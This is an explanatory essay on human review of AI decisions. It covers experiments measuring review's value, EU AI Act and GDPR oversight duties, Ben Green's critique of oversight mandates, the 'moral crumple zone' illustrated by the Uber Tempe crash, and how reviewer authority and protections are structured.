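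*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release people without requiring a cash payment. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on an algorithm's risk scores. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in about 25% of those cases, compared with 30% of the cases in which the judge did not see it. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions.

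The recommendations alone tended to be less accurate than the judge, so the higher agreement was not evidence of better decisions. In particular, they were more often for cash bail when the person would have committed no crime if released without it. Replacing the judge with a language model also produced worse decisions, though the paper is from 2024 and current models may do better.

### How to measure the value of review

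For written answers, a company can have independent judges assess both the model's draft and the reviewed version, without knowing which is which. This gives *e*, *h* and *f* directly. Several people should judge each answer, since even experienced moderators disagree about what is correct. If the model's error rate is 5% and the reviewer performs as in the first table, the company needs about 3,200 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement to 3.9%.

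That comparison measures only how review changes the text. A reviewed answer may also arrive too late to be useful, or users may check it less carefully because they assume an expert already has. To include these effects, the company can randomly send some outputs to reviewers and release the rest without review, then have independent judges assess the outcomes. It would need about 5,500 outputs in each group to detect the same improvement. It should also record reviewers' time and weight each mistake by the harm it does.

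Decisions about people are harder to assess, because acting on a prediction can hide whether it was right. If a company closes an account, it never learns whether the user would have caused harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem and show that random assignment largely solves it for comparisons between two procedures.

Suppose a company randomly divides 2,000 flagged accounts into two equal groups. Ordinary reviewers decide the first group, and specialists decide the second:

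| | Ordinary reviewers | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts left open | 900 | 930 |
| Of these, later caused harm | 20 | 15 |
| Of these, caused no harm | 880 | 915 |

Nobody knows how many of the closed accounts were harmless, but the company divided the accounts at random, so the two groups should contain roughly the same number of harmless users. The specialists left 35 more harmless users alone, so they must have closed about 35 fewer accounts by mistake. They also missed five fewer harmful users, although a difference that small could be due to chance. Overall, the specialists made about 40 fewer mistakes.

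This reasoning works only if the procedure affects the outcome solely through the decision. In Dane County, for instance, hearing their risk scores from a judge might have changed how defendants behaved after release, whatever the judge decided.

A company shouldn't leave potentially dangerous answers unreviewed just to create a control group. It can instead keep a person in charge of every case and randomly vary what that person sees, as the researchers did in Dane County. Although the algorithm there never decided a case alone, Ben-Michael and colleagues used the data to calculate upper and lower limits on how it would have compared with the judge if it had.

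Walter (2023) argues that organisations should use human overseers only in settings where they are proven to prevent harm. This standard is sensible for everyday errors but may be too strict for rare disasters, because a trial with 5,500 outputs in each group would probably contain no example of an error that occurs once in 100,000. An organisation can estimate *h* for such errors by planting realistic ones in reviewers' normal work, and *f* by having independent judges check a sample of the ordinary outputs that reviewers changed or blocked. It can then use the cost formula to decide whether to keep the review, though the answer will still depend on a guess about how often the disaster would happen.

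## Who has authority and who is responsible

Suppose an employer has a language model rank 200 job applicants. A recruiter reads the top 20 files, changes the order where the model seems wrong, and invites ten people to an interview. The model has ranked one strong candidate 140th because it treated parental leave as unemployment. The recruiter could correct this but never opens the file. European Union law divides the duty to prevent such mistakes between the system's supplier and the employer, and gives the applicant separate rights.

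### What the AI Act asks of suppliers and deployers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main oversight duties on uses that it classes as high-risk, including the ranking of job applicants. Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that supplies the system. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

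- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

The article requires oversight to be effective but does not specify what share of errors reviewers must catch. A provider can warn the recruiter about automation bias, but the warning may not change what the recruiter does. Even training did not fully protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from this bias.

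The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the system is being used. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. An article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many teams treat an organisational chart as enough proof of oversight. A chart can show who manages the recruiter, but not whether the recruiter can reject a ranking without permission.

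These duties fall on organisations. The recruiter has no personal duty under either article, and someone using a coding agent for a private hobby does not count as a deployer.

### When the duties begin

The employer does not have to comply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for hiring and the other listed high-risk uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the original 2026 date, which is no longer correct.

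The delay occurred partly because the technical standards for complying with the law were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updates.

The rules will cover a system already on the market in December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. A private employer could therefore keep using an older ranking system without the oversight that Article 14 requires. This exception may not last long for language models, which companies replace often, but it's unclear whether replacing one model with another always counts as a significant change.

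### Which uses of a language model are covered

The high-risk list covers particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It includes models that rank applicants or decide who receives public benefits, but normally not a chatbot that answers employees' general questions.

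Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list, because human involvement cannot change what the system is for. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that performs a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has already finished, but not if the system profiles people. Splitting the work among several agents does not avoid the classification either, because the Commission would assess agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system.

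General-purpose products such as ChatGPT are harder to classify. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user decides what such a tool is for, so an employer that uses one for hiring may take on the provider's duties. The European Commission's draft puts more responsibility on the maker. A system counts as high-risk if the company markets it for almost any purpose and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising shows recruiters using the product.

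The two positions can be consistent. If a maker clearly excludes use in hiring in all its materials, the duties could fall on an employer who ignores the exclusion, but a maker that promotes use in hiring would bear them itself. The guidelines are not binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The list does not mention ordinary programming, safety review of chatbot conversations, or forum moderation. A company therefore does not breach Article 14 merely by letting a coding agent run without permission prompts.

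### Rights for the person affected

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

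A 2023 Court of Justice ruling made it harder for an organisation to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a reviewer who agrees with everything. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. The candidate in 140th place could make a similar argument, since nobody read that file and the recruiter's care over the top 20 did not help the other 180 applicants.

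The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, requires human involvement at the complaint stage. Under Article 20, online platforms must give users at least six months to challenge a removal or suspension free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, which cannot be fully automated. The original removal can be, so only users who complain are guaranteed human involvement. The smallest companies are generally exempt. The article covers only services that spread users' posts to the public, so a ban from a private chatbot may fall outside it.

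China considered requiring a person to step in much sooner. Draft rules on humanlike AI services would have required a human operator to take over when a user expressed an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published the final rules in April 2026, and they took effect on July 15. They cover services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with users. Mayer Brown's account concerns the draft, so the final rules may not include the takeover requirement.

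A duty to have a person take over conversations with users at risk would require far more staff than reviewing complaints does. If staff spent 20 minutes with each of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week who may show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, the work would take 400,000 hours a week, or about 10,000 full-time employees. Limiting takeovers to clear statements of intent would reduce the number, but a company would still need enough people on duty at all hours. A law that required takeovers but set no response time could leave users waiting.

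### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that oversight requirements can protect bad systems. Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them rely on people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although most of the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.

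If the assumption is wrong, the requirement can do harm. An agency can defend a flawed system by saying that an official makes the final decision, which draws attention away from whether it should use the system at all. When the system hurts someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the official for missing the error. But the official may not have chosen the system, seen how it works or had time to question it.

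Human discretion can make a questionable system acceptable, as a 2016 Wisconsin case illustrates. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose maker kept its method secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge was free to disregard the score. That freedom is of limited use to a judge who cannot tell when the score is wrong.

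Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before anyone has to supervise the system. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only with approval.

Suppose a benefits office wants caseworkers to approve decisions drafted by a language model. In a trial with 50 planted errors, the caseworkers catch 15, or 30%. Under Green's proposal, the office could not use their approval as its main argument for buying the system. It could improve the drafts, redesign the review and run another trial, or drop the plan.

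Caseworkers may be more alert in a two-week trial than after a year of routine approvals, so the office would have to repeat the test after launch. Democratic approval suits a public agency better than a private company, although a regulator or a large customer could demand the same evidence from a company. Even so, a trial would give the office information that it cannot get from a rule requiring a competent person to be present.

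### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this shifting of blame. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, a person absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the reputation of the technology, "at the expense of the nearest human operator". The European Union's data protection supervisor cites Elish when warning organisations not to use human oversight to deflect accountability.

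In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept changing how it classified her. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The company had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving and cut the operators in each car from two to one.

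The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down shortly before the crash. Police said she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

Federal investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the immediate cause of the crash, but they also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its failure to prevent the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had designed a job that was mostly watching a car drive correctly, then removed the colleague who might have noticed that Vasquez was distracted.

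A reviewer's signature on a language model's output can shift blame for errors to the reviewer, but a reviewer who takes the blame is not in a moral crumple zone if they could have caught the error. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* could have looked up the invented cases. A clinician who could not open the medical record is in a moral crumple zone when blamed for an error that only the record would have revealed.

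Several parties can also share responsibility for a single error. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish the providers that build a model, the integrators that connect it to documents and tools, the deployers that decide how to use it, and the people who oversee it. If the benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, the integrator may have supplied an outdated rule, and the office may have given the caseworker only two minutes to check the draft. If investigators blamed only the caseworker, both problems would remain.

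### What a named person can still do

Some defenders of human review accept much of this evidence but think catching errors is only one of its purposes. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe nine roles that people can have in an automated system. These include correcting mistakes, justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected and keeping the system working when something unexpected happens.

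The philosopher and computer scientist Reuben Binns argues in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) that individual justice requires someone to consider each case on its own merits. A candidate who took parental leave, for example, could explain that to a recruiter. A model could also read the explanation and might respond well, but the employer would still need someone with authority to act if it did not. A person can also refuse to carry out an order that is legal but plainly cruel in a particular case.

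Removing that person could leave the candidate with nobody to approach. A published accuracy rate of 98% does not help a candidate whose case is among the 2% decided wrongly. These are strong reasons to give candidates a person to appeal to, but the recruiter may still miss errors that nobody complains about.

Green's proposal also allows organisations to keep people involved. The benefits office could let caseworkers hear objections and reverse refusals even though they caught only 30% of the planted errors. It would have to show that the drafts were accurate enough without relying on those caseworkers to find mistakes. It would also need to make complaining easy, because people who lose their benefits may be ill, afraid of officials or unable to read the decision.

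### Who gets the final decision

Chaturvedi and colleagues found that language model researchers often call for human oversight without stating who reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. In an article for the IAPP, Dinstein and Kim of Marsh McLennan also ask whether the reviewer can override the tool or only report a problem. For a customer service chatbot, they suggest that the reviewers be experienced staff with the authority to intervene in decisions such as refunds.

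The choice changes which errors get through. Suppose an automated system flags 1,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to dangerous users. Any one reviewer would close 80% of the dangerous accounts and 5% of the harmless ones. If two people judge the accounts independently and are equally skilled, the results are:

| Who can close an account | Dangerous accounts closed | Harmless accounts closed |
|---|---|---|
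| One reviewer decides | 80 | 45 |
| A reviewer recommends and a manager decides | 64 | 2 |
| Two reviewers must agree | 64 | 2 |
| Either of two reviewers can decide | 96 | 88 |

Having a reviewer recommend closure to a manager gives the same result as requiring two reviewers to agree, because both arrangements need two people to favour closure. If the two disagree, a manager's refusal usually ends the case, as it did when OpenAI's managers decided against a police referral, whereas two reviewers of equal rank would need a third person to decide. If the manager approves every recommendation without reading the file, the result is the same as with a single reviewer.

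The figures also hold only if the reviewers make mistakes independently, which is less likely if the second reviewer sees the first one's decision. For remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd, the AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. But lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt police and border authorities, even though a false match in such work might lead to an arrest.

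A company can require fewer approvals for temporary actions than for permanent ones. Any one reviewer could pause an agent or suspend an account for a day, while a permanent ban would need two people to agree. This would catch more of the dangerous users quickly and give the second reviewer time to correct false alarms. It works poorly where even a short interruption does damage, such as when someone depends on the account for urgent work.

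### Reviewers who object

Giving reviewers authority does little good if they risk their jobs by using it. Colleen Taylor, who worked on Australia's Robodebt scheme, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to warn that the scheme was treating people unfairly. The government kept the scheme's central method until late 2019.

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects some reviewers. It covers companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and delivery services. These companies must give the people who oversee automated decisions the authority to override those decisions, and cannot dismiss or discipline them for doing so. A human must also make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law.

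Article 26 of the AI Act requires reviewers to have "authority" and "support" but does not as explicitly ban punishing them. EU whistleblower law protects employees who report breaches of the Act, such as an illegal ranking system, but gives less protection to a recruiter whose manager complains that they override a legal system too often.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, protects certain safety employees at leading AI companies who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed eight people and injured 27, so an employee who disclosed a warning about an attack of that size could not have relied on this definition.

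An organisation can go further than the law by recording each objection, who overruled it and why. If harm follows, the reviewer can show that they raised the problem, and investigators can examine the manager's decision. The organisation also has to protect reviewers who object honestly but turn out to be wrong. Otherwise, reviewers will speak up only when they are certain, and the most useful warnings often come earlier.

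### Keeping review separate from product targets

A reviewer may have formal authority but no time to use it. If a manager expects 40 files an hour and a proper check takes three minutes, the reviewer can properly check at most 20, even if they approve the rest unread. Pay and promotion can also keep reviewers from using their authority if managers reward quick approvals or count overrides as delays.

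The EU's voluntary code of practice for makers of general-purpose models offers one way to separate these roles. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies must assign four responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The executive who supports and monitors risk management cannot also be in charge of research or product development, so they can object to a launch without missing a sales target of their own.

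The code also requires companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. This matters because a product team can weaken an independent reviewer without overruling anyone, for example by withholding test results until the day before a launch. However, the separation applies only to senior managers and severe risks, not to the recruiter or a contractor paid for each conversation they read. For them, the deployer would have to measure how long a careful check takes, set review times accordingly, and let someone outside the product team decide when to slow the queue.
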